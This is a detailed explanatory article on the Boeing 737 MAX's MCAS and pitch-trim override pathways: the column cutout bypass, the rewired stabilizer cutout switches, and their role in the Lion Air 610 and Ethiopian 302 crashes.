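# Override Pathways and Manual Trim Authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

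## How does a 737 pilot control pitch, and what did MCAS do to that control?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, a twin-engined, single-aisle airliner that dates from the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first MAX model, the 737-8, in March 2017, as an amendment to its approval of the previous version, the 737 Next Generation (737 NG). The MAX had larger engines and used less fuel. It also had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail without a command from the pilots.

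On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed into farmland minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights a false reading from one sensor on the nose set off MCAS, which repeatedly tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down until the pilots lost control.

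Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the US ban lasted twenty months. The pilots of both aircraft had several ways to stop or reverse MCAS's commands. To understand why none of these methods saved either aircraft, one has to know how a 737 holds its nose up.

### Stabilizer, elevator and trim

Pitch is the rise and fall of the nose, and two surfaces at the tail control it. The larger is the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing that tilts as a whole. The smaller is the elevator, which runs along the stabilizer's rear edge and is actually a pair, one on each side. When a pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator swings up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises. Pushing it forward has the opposite effect.

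A pilot could control pitch with the elevator alone, but would have to keep pushing or pulling on the column whenever the aircraft was out of balance, and the balance changes with speed, flap setting and fuel. Tilting the stabilizer removes the need for that force. Trim is the stabilizer position at which the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the column, and mistrim is the difference between that position and the actual one.

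A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree. The range is 17.1 units, according to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) in its final report on flight 302, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). Zero is the nose-down end. *Two tragic flights, 12 problems* (The Seattle Times, 2019) puts level flight at 4.7 units, though the right figure varies with load and speed. Level flight is therefore much closer to the nose-down stop than to the nose-up one.

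The elevator can make up for a small mistrim, and pilots use it that way all the time. It cannot make up for a large one. Let *m* be the mistrim in degrees, *e* the deflection of the elevator, and *k* the pitching effect of one degree of elevator as a fraction of the effect of one degree of stabilizer. The fraction is below one, because the elevator is only the rear part of the tail. The pilot holds the nose steady when

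*k* × *e* = *m*.

The elevator has a mechanical limit, *e*max. Once the mistrim exceeds *k* × *e*max, no position of the column will balance the aircraft.

A pilot may not be strong enough to move the elevator through its full travel. Hydraulic power moves the elevators, so the pilot does not feel the air load on them. Instead, the elevator feel computer supplies artificial resistance based on the pressure of the oncoming air and the position of the stabilizer. The column becomes heavier as the aircraft flies faster. A separate module roughly doubles the column force when the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. That module also uses the angle-of-attack sensors, so a sensor that falsely indicates a stall can make the column heavier at a critical time.

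The EAIB calculated that the crew of flight 302 pulled with up to 180 pounds of force after the last MCAS activation, with the stabilizer at about 1 unit, but the nose kept dropping.

### What can move the stabilizer

A single electric motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, which raises or lowers the front of the stabilizer. Two brakes hold the stabilizer still when nothing is driving it. The motor takes commands from four places, and the pilots can also turn the screw by hand:

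- The thumb switches on each pilot's control wheel. This is main electric trim. There are two switches side by side, one to arm the motor and one to give it a direction, and the pilot has to press both.
- The autopilot, which trims the aircraft while it is engaged so that the elevator does not have to hold a steady load.
- Speed trim, an older function that works when a pilot is flying by hand. It moves the stabilizer nose-down as the aircraft slows and nose-up as it speeds up, which nudges the aircraft back towards the speed at which the pilot last trimmed it.
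- MCAS, which Boeing added to the speed trim system for the MAX.
- The manual trim wheels, one on each side of the centre stand between the pilots. Cables run from the wheels to the jackscrew, and each wheel has a fold-out handle.

Speed trim, MCAS and the autopilot are all software in the 737's two flight control computers (FCCs). The trim wheels turn whenever the trim motor runs. Speed trim operates most in the climb after take-off, so 737 pilots were used to seeing the wheels turn by themselves in the first minutes of a flight.

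When these trim inputs conflict, the hand wheel takes precedence, followed by the thumb switches and then the automatic commands, according to Satcom Guru, an engineering blog whose writer traced the trim circuits from maintenance manuals and published diagrams. The writer warns that the diagrams may not match every aircraft, but the EAIB describes the same order: a pilot who turns the wheel can overcome the autopilot or the electric trim, and pressing the thumb switches immediately overrides any MCAS command.

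The circuits also differ in how far they can move the stabilizer. In Satcom Guru's reading, the thumb switches stop at an intermediate nose-down limit when the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) are up. The limit is there to contain a runaway, or uncommanded movement. Automatic commands could continue to a lower limit that Boeing meant for flight with the flaps down. The Seattle Times reports that the stabilizer on flight 302 at one point reached 0.4 units, almost the end of the scale.

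### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has bigger engines than the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. Without MCAS, this would make the control column lighter to pull than US rules permit in a few conditions, chiefly near a stall and in hard turns. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) lists five sections of the regulations that apply here. Pilots recognise an approaching stall partly by the column getting heavier.

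Manufacturers choose how to meet such rules, and Boeing chose software. MCAS made the column heavier indirectly, by moving the stabilizer nose-down. The pilot then had to pull the column farther back, and therefore harder, to hold the same attitude. When the manoeuvre ended, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to roughly where it had been. Airline pilots seldom fly in these conditions, and most would never have encountered MCAS in normal service.

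The FAA describes MCAS as a function that adjusted the feel of the column, a narrower account than that of The Seattle Times and other newspapers, which have called it an anti-stall system. The FAA's account makes the design look stranger, because MCAS adjusted that feel by moving the most powerful pitch control on the aircraft.

MCAS became stronger during development. Boeing first designed it for high-speed wind-up turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn, and then extended it to high angles of attack at low speed. At low speed, MCAS had to move the stabilizer further because a tail surface has less effect in slower air. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators that examined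 the MAX's certification. The final limit was 2.5 degrees per activation, although FAA officials had understood from Boeing's first safety assessment that it was 0.6, according to The Seattle Times.

### The logic as first certified

An angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that lines up with the oncoming air to measure the angle between the air and the aircraft. The MAX has one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, because a single FCC controlled the speed trim system and read the sensor on its own side. The left FCC had control when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.

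The original design ran as follows:

1. MCAS could activate only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. It did so when the AOA reading rose above a threshold that depended on Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.
2. The FCC then drove the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of the movement depended on AOA and Mach number. At low speed it could reach 2.5 degrees; at higher speeds it was smaller.
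3. If the AOA reading fell back far enough, MCAS returned the stabilizer to about its original position and was ready to act again.
4. If a pilot pressed the thumb switches, MCAS stopped and the stabilizer moved as the pilot commanded. Five seconds after the pilot let go, if the AOA reading was still high, MCAS started again.

In a real approach to a stall, step 3 ends the episode by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack and therefore the sensor's reading. With a broken sensor, the episode doesn't end this way, because nothing the pilot does to the aircraft changes the reading.

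Both crashes began with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement unit. On flight 302, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off and stuck there. A stall would normally threaten before 20 degrees, according to The Seattle Times. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The EAIB found no trace of a bird on the runway and held that nobody had properly examined electrical faults. Whatever the cause, MCAS acted on the false reading because its software did not compare the left sensor with the right.

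In step 4, the pilots' own override contributed to the fault, because MCAS reset when they released the thumb switch. With a stuck high reading and no use of the switches, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer once and stopped. A press of any length, even a fraction of a second, allowed it to activate again five seconds later. According to the EAIB, the logic assumed that a crew that used the switches would keep trimming until the aircraft was completely back in balance. The aircraft would then have been in balance before each new activation. The FAA adds that each command was a fixed increment regardless of the stabilizer's position, so nothing in the function prevented one activation from adding to the last.

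### The arithmetic of one activation

A full activation of 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second takes

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds.

MCAS moved the stabilizer quickly by the standards of automatic trim on the 737. It worked only with the flaps up but used the flaps-down rate of 0.27 degrees a second, three times the rate of ordinary speed trim with the flaps up. At the slower rate, about 0.09 degrees a second, the same movement would have taken nearly 28 seconds. Satcom Guru notes that the slower rate had been set with a runaway in mind, assuming three seconds of uninterrupted movement. In three seconds, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree at the slower rate and 0.8 of a degree at the rate MCAS used.

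How quickly could the pilots put it back? Take 0.2 degrees a second for the thumb switches with the flaps up. That value is a working assumption. The EAIB gives no figure, only that main electric trim is faster than automatic trim at the same flap setting, and that comparison does not apply to MCAS, which was using the other setting's rate. On the assumption,

2.5 ÷ 0.2 = 12.5 seconds.

The pilot takes about a third longer to undo an MCAS activation than MCAS takes to complete it. A different thumb-switch trim rate would change the 12.5-second figure, but the pilot is slower than MCAS at any rate below 0.27 degrees per second.

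Undoing a full MCAS movement takes twelve and a half seconds of nose-up trim, which is a long time to hold down a switch, particularly for a pilot used to trimming in short bursts. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 4.7 units, MCAS runs its full course, and the pilot trims nose-up for three seconds. That recovers 0.6 of a degree and leaves the stabilizer 1.9 degrees from where it started. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS activates again. If the pilot again trims for three seconds, the stabilizer ends up 3.8 degrees from where it started. It is now at 0.9 units, close to the stop, about half a minute after the first movement began.

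A quicker pilot can lose ground as well, only less visibly. If MCAS runs for *a* seconds before the pilot interrupts it, and the pilot then trims for *b* seconds, the change in mistrim over the cycle is

0.27*a* − 0.2*b*.

To cancel an MCAS activation, the pilot must trim nose-up for 1.35 times as long as MCAS ran. If the pilot promptly stops MCAS after three seconds each time but trims for only two, each cycle adds 0.41 degrees of nose-down mistrim and lasts ten seconds, including the pause. Ten cycles add 4.1 degrees in 100 seconds, though no single cycle looks like an emergency. These examples assume constant rates, and real activations got smaller as the aircraft sped up, but mistrim did accumulate in practice.

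On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, and the aircraft stayed in the air. The data suggest that the first officer then took over and countered two further activations with only short flicks of the trim switches, and the stabilizer moved farther nose-down. The Seattle Times reconstruction centers on this contrast. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the last activation came about five seconds after two short presses of the switches. It moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1 in roughly five seconds, or about 0.26 degrees a second, which matches the certified rate within rounding.

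### The means of override

The pilots could act on the elevator, the trim motor, the motor's power supply or the jackscrew itself. Some of these means only stop the stabilizer where it is. Only the thumb switches and the hand-turned wheel can bring it back. Undoing one full MCAS activation with the wheel takes about 37 turns, at about 15 turns per unit of trim.

| Means of override | What it acts on | What it was expected to do |
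|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column back, for elevator | The elevator | Raise the nose against the stabilizer, which stays where it is |
| Pulling the column back, for column cutout | The electrical signals to the trim motor | Stop nose-down trim for as long as the pilot pulls; on the MAX, Boeing bypassed this while MCAS was active |
| Thumb switches (main electric trim) | The trim motor | Stop any automatic movement at once, then move the stabilizer back into trim |
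| Stabilizer trim cutout switches | The power supply to the trim motor | Stop all electric movement of the stabilizer, whether automatic or from the thumb switches |
| Holding the trim wheel | The jackscrew, through the cables | Stop the stabilizer by grip alone while the motor is running |
| Turning the trim wheel | The jackscrew, through the cables | Move the stabilizer back into trim without electric power |

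## Why did pulling back on the column not stop MCAS?

A pilot who feels the nose drop pulls back on the control column. On the 737 NG, this raised the elevators and, once the column had moved far enough, opened a switch that stopped the stabilizer from trimming further nose-down. On the MAX, pulling back still raised the elevators, but it did not stop the stabilizer while MCAS was trimming it nose-down.

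### How the column cutout works

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, all 737 models have column cutout switches. The NG and the MAX have them in two switching modules, one for each pilot's column. A mechanical link joins the columns, so a pull by either pilot normally works both modules. The sequence, pieced together from the wiring that Satcom Guru traced, is this:

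1. A thumb switch or an FCC sends the trim motor its arming and direction signals. Both pass through the switching modules on the way.
2. The pilot pulls back. A small pull leaves the circuit alone, but a "significant" one, in Satcom Guru's word, opens the aft switch.
3. The open aft switch blocks nose-down commands and lets nose-up commands through. A push far enough forward opens a second switch, which does the reverse.
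4. The motor stops, and its brakes hold the stabilizer where it is. The module also signals to the FCC that the cutout has tripped.
5. When the pilot relaxes the column, the switch closes. If the faulty command is still there, the stabilizer starts moving again.

The cutout therefore interrupts trim only while somebody holds the column. Boeing also provided an override switch in case a column switch stuck open, which would stop the thumb switches from trimming in one direction. Pilots could therefore bypass the column cutout before MCAS existed, but they had to operate the override switch themselves.

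### What the cutout did for earlier Boeing jets

Boeing fitted column cutouts to the 707 in the 1950s and then to the 727, 737, 747, 757 and 767. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, argues in a later essay on his blog, satcom.guru, that the cutouts both stopped a runaway and limited how much mistrim it could cause.

The balance equation for the elevator, *k* × *e* = *m*, shows why. As a nose-down runaway increases the mistrim *m*, a pilot who wants to hold the nose level has to keep increasing the elevator deflection *e*. At some deflection, *e*cut, the column reaches the aft switch and the stabilizer stops. In steady flight the mistrim can therefore never exceed

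*k* × *e*cut,

and the pilot still has the elevator travel between *e*cut and *e*max in hand for raising the nose. Lemme's illustration is a switch that opens at half of the column's travel, which leaves the other half in reserve.

The limit on mistrim depends on the column's position, not on how long the runaway lasts. A fast runaway reaches the limit sooner than a slow one, but both stop at the same mistrim. The pilot also does not have to work out what is wrong, since holding the nose up is enough to trip the column cutout switch.

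Lemme writes that the switches worked exactly as designed on all those aircraft over all those years, though this is his judgement as an engineer and he gives no failure statistics. He adds that speed trim on the 757 and 747-400 used two sets of inputs and two processors, so a single fault could not drive the stabilizer, while the 737's speed trim had only one channel. He believes the 737's system went more than thirty years without serious trouble because the column cutout contained its faults.

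### Why MCAS needed a way round

Boeing wanted MCAS to make the column harder to pull back. In a wind-up turn, the column is already well back, so the aft cutout switch is open. The existing cutout would have blocked MCAS's nose-down command when it was needed, so MCAS could not have worked without a change to the cutout.

According to KNKT, Boeing solved this by changing the first officer's switching module so that the aft switch had no effect while MCAS was active. Satcom Guru's diagrams show an FCC output labeled "MCAS Engage", which the NG does not have, operating a relay in the module. The relay sends the nose-down command around the open aft switch and selects the faster, flaps-down trim rate. Boeing's certification plan, which Satcom Guru quotes from the KNKT report, describes a separate signal for each function, but the effect on the pilot is the same. The normal cutout returned when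 MCAS stopped.

A single false high AOA reading both started the nose-down command and disabled the switch that would have stopped it.

Boeing's engineers considered a mistaken MCAS signal and acknowledged in their safety analysis that MCAS created new ways for a runaway to continue despite the column cutout. They put the probability that input failures would make the FCC send a false, undetectable MCAS Engage signal at less than one in a billion. Lemme reads this figure as covering only corruption inside the computer. The engineers treated any AOA value marked as valid as accurate, but a bent or misaligned vane sends values marked as valid. A separate Boeing assessment put erroneous AOA data at about one case in 100,000 flight hours, which is ten thousand times more likely. If Lemme has read the documents correctly, the one-in-a-billion figure left out the fault that occurred on both flights.

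### The same runaway on a 737 NG and on a MAX

A hypothetical NG and MAX are in level flight with the flaps up, each flown by hand. On each, a fault commands nose-down trim for 9.3 seconds, the length of one full MCAS activation. On the NG, a speed trim fault moves the stabilizer at the ordinary flaps-up rate of 0.09 degrees a second. On the MAX, a faulty MCAS activation moves it at 0.27 degrees a second. Two seconds after the trim starts, both pilots pull back far enough to open the aft switch. That reaction time is realistic, since KNKT found that the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back less than two seconds into the first activation.

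| Time | 737 NG | 737 MAX, MCAS active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stabilizer starts moving nose-down | Stabilizer starts moving nose-down, three times as fast |
| 2 s | The pull opens the aft switch; the stabilizer stops, 0.18 degrees out of trim | The pull opens the aft switch, but the relay bypasses it; 0.54 degrees out of trim and still moving |
| 4 s | 0.18 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 9.3 s | 0.18 degrees; the fault ends | 2.5 degrees; MCAS completes its command |
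| To undo it | About 1 second on the thumb switches | About 12.5 seconds on the thumb switches |

The last row again uses 0.2 degrees a second for the thumb switches, a figure the JATR confirms in a passage quoted on satcom.guru. An NG pilot who pulled more gently would open the switch later and end up with more mistrim than the table shows, but never more than the ceiling.

Boeing had made two changes at once, the bypass and the faster rate, which together put the pilot in this example 2.5 degrees out of trim after 9.3 seconds. With the fast rate and a working cutout, the error would have been 0.54 degrees. With the bypass and the old slow rate, it would have been 0.84 degrees after 9.3 seconds and still growing, but slowly enough to leave the pilot time to notice.

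The recorded data from Lion Air 610 look much like the right-hand column of the table. The captain pulled back within two seconds but did not use the thumb switches until the stabilizer had run nose-down for ten seconds. At the second activation he used them after eight seconds. KNKT concluded that the crew were reacting to the increasing force on the column, not to MCAS, and called their delay in trimming "understandable". A different crew, flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor on the previous flight, also began by pulling back.

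The elevators could not compensate for the nose-down trim that the column cutout no longer stopped. In simulator sessions after the Lion Air 610 crash, participants needed significant force to hold the column after one full MCAS activation. After two activations without trimming in between, one participant described the force as "too heavy". The flight recorder on Lion Air 610 recorded 103 pounds of force on the column near the end of the flight, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull.

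### Which runaways the column could still stop

The bypass was narrow. In Satcom Guru's reading of the MAX circuits, the column still stopped:

- nose-down commands from speed trim, whenever MCAS was not active;
- nose-down commands from the autopilot, which a hard enough pull on the column would disconnect in any case;
- nose-up commands from speed trim or the autopilot, because MCAS Engage did not touch the forward switch;
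- a stuck thumb switch, in either direction.

Even in these cases, the column switches did slightly less on the MAX than on the NG. An open column switch interrupted both the arming and direction signals of a runaway automatic command on the NG, but only the direction signal on the MAX. Lemme warns that he worked from diagrams he found online and may have misread them. The main point does not rest on his diagrams, however, because KNKT describes the same exception for MCAS and return to normal afterwards.

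This exception was hard for pilots to discover because the column behaved as it did on the NG in every runaway except one caused by MCAS, and no light or message came on when an MCAS runaway began. The clearest sign was the trim wheel, which kept turning while the pilot pulled back. KNKT thought the crew of Lion Air 610 might have missed even that. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, ran continuously from just after lift-off and could have drowned out the sound of the wheel.

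### What pilots knew about the change

The pilots' manuals and training did not cover this. Boeing and the FAA had discussed the contents of the MAX manuals for several years. In talks that began in March 2016, the month Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, the company proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew operations manual and the table of differences between the NG and the MAX. The FAA accepted the reasoning, though KNKT notes that nobody formally recorded it in the meeting minutes. In July 2017, the board that sets pilot training for each aircraft type published its final report, whose differences table did not mention MCAS.

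Boeing gave three reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals: it worked in the background without crew input, pilots already had a procedure for a malfunction, and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal flying. A US regulation also keeps out of the manuals any information that does not bear directly on airworthiness or that concerns things outside the crew's control.

The reasoning for leaving MCAS out of the manual is weakest on the column cutout. Even if pilots had no need to know that MCAS existed, they needed to know that pulling back on the column, which stopped every nose-down runaway on the NG, would not stop MCAS. The manual omitted this exception along with MCAS, so an NG pilot who moved to the MAX had every reason to think that the column still worked as before.

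KNKT held that crews should have known about MCAS and that the knowledge would have improved their chances. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight figured out without that knowledge that they should turn off the electric trim, but only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and twelve MCAS activations.

Boeing and the FAA wrote to operators soon after the Lion Air crash. In a message of 10 November 2018, Boeing described MCAS, including its 2.5-degree limit and trim rate, and listed two ways to oppose it: the thumb switches and the stabilizer trim cutout switches. According to satcom.guru, the message did not mention that the aft column cutout was disabled. Readers could only infer this because the list omitted the column.

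The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November, issued four months before Flight 302 crashed, was confusing. It told pilots to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches, and one of its conditions was "if relaxing the column causes the trim to move". That test makes sense on an aircraft where holding the column back stops the trim, because letting go then starts it again. With MCAS active, holding the column back did not stop the trim, so the test could not identify the fault the directive was about.

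### The case for the bypass and the case against it

Without correction, the MAX did not meet the requirements on column force, and in 2016 Boeing told the FAA that it had tried aerodynamic devices on the wing with only limited success. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot pulled back, so it had to bypass the column cutout switch, which would have stopped that trim. The bypass lasted only while MCAS was active, and the thumb switches still overrode all automatic trim. Boeing also believed that a pilot could counter a single activation with the column alone. KNKT adds a commercial motive, which is that MCAS made the MAX handle enough like the NG that pilots would not need simulator training to move between them.

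Lemme objects that Boeing removed the column cutout for MCAS and put no other protection in its place. Before MCAS, a pilot could stop a nose-down runaway by pulling back on the column, which pilots do by instinct. With MCAS, the pilot also had to trim with the thumb switches in the same few seconds, and Boeing assumed that pilots would do this as promptly as they had always pulled. Lemme argues that removing the cutout should by itself have forced Boeing to make MCAS safe against any single fault. The aircraft already had the hardware for this, with two AOA sensors and a second processor in each FCC that could check the first.

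Lemme has the stronger argument, though the bypass itself may not have been the mistake. If the angle of attack really is high, the designers intended MCAS to trim nose-down against the pilot's pull, and a bypass is a reasonable way to allow that. The bypass became dangerous because a single sensor could switch it on. Satcom Guru notes that on both aircraft the two AOA readings differed so much that comparing them would have kept MCAS from triggering. MCAS Engage would then have stayed off, and the aft switch would have worked normally.

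## What did the cutout switches turn off?

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, but the pilots could still cut electric power to the trim motor with the stabilizer trim cutout switches. These were two guarded toggles side by side on the centre stand, behind the throttles. They were in the same place as on the NG but had new labels. Boeing had also rewired them, so a MAX pilot could no longer switch off automatic trim and still trim with the thumb switches.

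### The NG had a switch for each source of commands

Early 737s had two trim motors. According to Satcom Guru (2019), one took the pilots' commands and the other took the autopilot's, which is why there were two cutout switches. For the NG, Boeing combined the motors into one but gave it two separate sets of electrical inputs and kept both switches.

In Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007), the handbook for NG crews, the labels are MAIN ELECT and AUTOPILOT. Lemme's tracing of the wiring on Satcom Guru shows what each switch interrupted:

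- When a pilot pressed the thumb switches, an arming signal and a direction signal ran through the column switches and then through MAIN ELECT. The arming signal closed a relay that connected the motor to its power supply. Moving MAIN ELECT to CUTOUT blocked both signals.
- When an FCC commanded trim, its own arming and direction signals ran through the column switches and then through AUTOPILOT. Moving AUTOPILOT to CUTOUT blocked those.

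The AUTOPILOT label was too narrow, because speed trim used the same line and the switch stopped that as well.

Accounts of the MAIN ELECT switch differ. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the MAX's return to service, describes the switch as cutting out only the pilots' commands. Lemme writes that it removed power from the motor, which would have stopped automatic trim too. The disagreement matters little for the MAX, because the argument there is about the AUTOPILOT switch, which on both accounts stopped the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working.

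### The MAX put both switches on one line

On the MAX, Boeing renamed the switches PRI and B/U, for primary and backup, and wired them in series on a 28-volt control line. The line powers the thumb switches on both control wheels and holds closed the relay that connects the motor to its main power. Opening either cutout switch breaks the line, so the thumb switches lose power, the relay opens, and the motor stops, whatever the FCC is commanding.

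The two switches differ slightly inside. A contributor to a pilots' forum thread, *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, noticed that the primary switch has a pair of contacts, apparently for a line between the FCC and the motor, that the backup lacks. This makes no difference to the pilot, since either switch cuts power to the motor.

A little algebra shows what changed. Let each switch count as 1 in its normal position and 0 at CUTOUT. On the NG, with *M* for MAIN ELECT and *A* for AUTOPILOT,

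thumb switches = *M*, automatic trim = *A*.

If Lemme is right about MAIN ELECT, automatic trim is *M* × *A* instead. Either way, *M* = 1 and *A* = 0 leaves the pilot with thumb switches and no automatic trim. On the MAX, with *P* for primary and *B* for backup,

thumb switches = automatic trim = *P* × *B*.

The thumb switches and automatic trim are now always on together or off together.

| Aircraft | Switches at CUTOUT | Thumb switches | Automatic trim | Hand wheel |
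|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 NG | None | Work | Works | Works |
| 737 NG | MAIN ELECT only | Off | Works (FAA) or off (Satcom Guru) | Works |
| 737 NG | AUTOPILOT only | Work | Off | Works |
| 737 NG | Both | Off | Off | Works |
| 737 MAX | None | Work | Works, including MCAS | Works |
| 737 MAX | PRI only | Off | Off | Works |
| 737 MAX | B/U only | Off | Off | Works |
| 737 MAX | Both | Off | Off | Works |

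The MAX lost the option shown in the third row. MCAS sent its commands over the same line as speed trim, so the AUTOPILOT switch would have stopped it if the MAX had kept the NG switches. Lemme calls that switch a possible substitute for an "MCAS OFF" switch, which the MAX did not have.

### What the crew lost along with MCAS

When a MAX crew used the cutout switches, they stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer any further, but the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it. They also disabled the thumb switches, which were the quickest way to bring it back. The crew then had to turn the trim wheel by hand, which can be very hard at high speed with a large mistrim.

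MCAS could also move the stabilizer past the nose-down limit of the thumb switches. With the flaps up, Boeing's NG manual gives that limit as 3.95 units, compared with 0.05 for automatic trim. The limit blocks only further nose-down trim, so a pilot can still use the thumb switches to trim nose-up from below it, provided the motor has power.

The order of actions therefore mattered a great deal on the MAX. Crews lost very little if they used the electric trim to rebalance the aircraft before moving the cutout switches. Boeing's guidance after the Lion Air crash mentioned this option but did not require it. Crews that moved the switches first, as anyone frightened of another nose-down movement might, could then trim only with the manual wheel.

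### Restoring electric trim also restored MCAS

If the trim wheel would not turn, the crew could regain use of the thumb switches by returning the cutout switches to their normal position. On the MAX, this also reconnected MCAS.

The cutout switches removed power from the trim motor but did not turn off MCAS. The software in the FCC kept running and receiving the same false AOA reading. The FAA explains that even on the redesigned aircraft, an FCC can generate trim commands after the pilot has moved the switches to CUTOUT. The warning lights then come on because the motor does not respond.

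With power restored, the thumb switches still overrode MCAS, but the five-second restart applied as before. To get out safely after one full activation, the crew had to:

1. return the cutout switches to normal;
2. hold the thumb switches nose-up for about 12.5 seconds without a significant break;
3. move a cutout switch back to CUTOUT within five seconds of letting go.

Correcting a larger mistrim took a longer press. Nothing in the cockpit displayed the five-second limit, and pilots had no reason to think a short press was worse than a long one.

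The crew of flight 302 reached the second step, but their two short presses provided far less trim than they needed. On a MAX with NG switches, a crew in the same position could have returned MAIN ELECT to normal and left AUTOPILOT at CUTOUT. They could then have trimmed in short or long bursts with no time limit. Returning both switches to normal would have re-enabled MCAS on that aircraft too.

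### Why Boeing changed the wiring

Lemme wrote about the change to the switches in early April 2019, less than a month after the second crash, in an addition to his post *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019). He said he did not yet understand the reasons for it. A month later, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, a Seattle Times article by Baker and Gates (2019), confirmed the change from flight manual documents. Boeing had declined to tell the reporters exactly what each switch did.

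Boeing said the new wiring made the function of the switches match its procedure, which had historically told pilots to move both switches to stop a runaway. It said it had kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface". *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says*, a report by Seattle public radio station KUOW, gives a version of the statement in which the commonality is with earlier 737 models.

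Neither reason explains why Boeing changed the wiring. Commonality explains why the MAX has two switches when one would do the same job. Matching function to procedure explains why Boeing thought crews would lose nothing, but the NG wiring already matched the procedure, since moving both NG switches stopped all electric trim. Lemme told Baker and Gates that the rewiring looked like "change for change's sake".

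The new wiring has an advantage that Boeing did not mention in these statements. With two switches in series, a single stuck contact cannot keep the motor running, and a pilot who moves only one switch in a hurry still stops the runaway. On the NG, if the FAA's description is right, a pilot who moved only MAIN ELECT would not have stopped an automatic runaway. The labels "primary" and "backup" suggest that Boeing was thinking about this kind of redundancy, but that is an inference from the circuit and the labels. A reader who suggested it in the comments on Lemme's blog was also guessing.

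Boeing's safety analysis of the MAX trim system should show what the switches turned off, but the pages under "Description of System Changes" are blank in the copy the FAA (2022) released in response to a freedom of information request. The analysis does reproduce the regulation on automatic systems, which requires that after a failure the pilot be able to make the "initial counteraction" without exceptional skill or strength, either by moving the flight controls in the normal way or by deactivating the system "or a failed portion thereof". This wording permits both the NG's AUTOPILOT switch, which let a pilot deactivate the failed portion, and the MAX's switches, which deactivated all electric trim. The regulation also requires the aircraft to remain safely controllable after any single failure, and the loss of the thumb switches is more relevant to that requirement.

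The FAA's list of differences between the NG and the MAX left out MCAS but included the cutout switches. Baker and Gates found that it described only a change to the panel's "nomenclature". A pilot reading the list would have learned that the labels were new but would have had no reason to suspect that the wiring had also changed.

### The case for the old layout

Lemme argues that with the NG switches, Boeing could have told crews in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, to move the AUTOPILOT switch alone. That would have stopped MCAS and left the thumb switches working, so the crew of flight 302 would never have needed the hand wheel or had to choose between it and MCAS. "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine," he told Baker and Gates.

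Boeing strongly disagreed with any suggestion that pilots should depart from "long-established and trained safety procedures". A veteran 737 test pilot and Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and union spokesman, both supported Boeing on the facts, telling Baker and Gates that they could think of no procedure that used only one switch. Lemme himself writes that no such procedure existed.

A pilot who sees the trim wheel running away cannot tell whether the fault is in a thumb switch, an FCC or the motor, so it made sense to move both switches and deal with every electrical cause at once. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, said that people pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are in no state to troubleshoot and need something instinctive to do.

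Moss's point is a reason not to ask pilots to choose a switch in the first seconds, but it isn't a reason to reject the NG wiring, because an NG pilot can also move both switches at once without thinking. The NG wiring only adds a choice the pilot can make later, when the aircraft is steadier and the trim wheel turns out to be too hard to turn.

### Would an NG crew have kept the thumb switches?

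Crews who followed the checklist would have been left with only the hand wheel on either the NG or the MAX, as in the fourth row of the table. According to the FAA, two NG checklists use the switches, one for a runaway stabilizer and one for trim that has stopped working, and each directs the pilot to place both switches at CUTOUT. The NG training manual, which Lemme quotes, also calls for both at CUTOUT before the pilot folds out the handles on the trim wheel.

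Boeing was right on this point, which is a reason to be less certain than Lemme about flight 302. If the MAX had kept the NG wiring and nothing else had changed, that crew would still have had the same checklist and the same heavy trim wheel. The old layout would have saved them only if somebody had written a new procedure, or if the crew had worked out that they should restore one switch and not the other. The AUTOPILOT label on one of the switches would not have helped them much, because MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. The wiring made no difference to Lion Air 610, because that crew never moved the switches.

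Boeing could have written a new procedure. A workable one might have kept the instinctive first step and added a second:

1. Move both switches to CUTOUT.
2. If the wheel is too heavy to turn, return MAIN ELECT to normal and trim with the thumb switches.
3. If the stabilizer starts to run away again, move MAIN ELECT back to CUTOUT.

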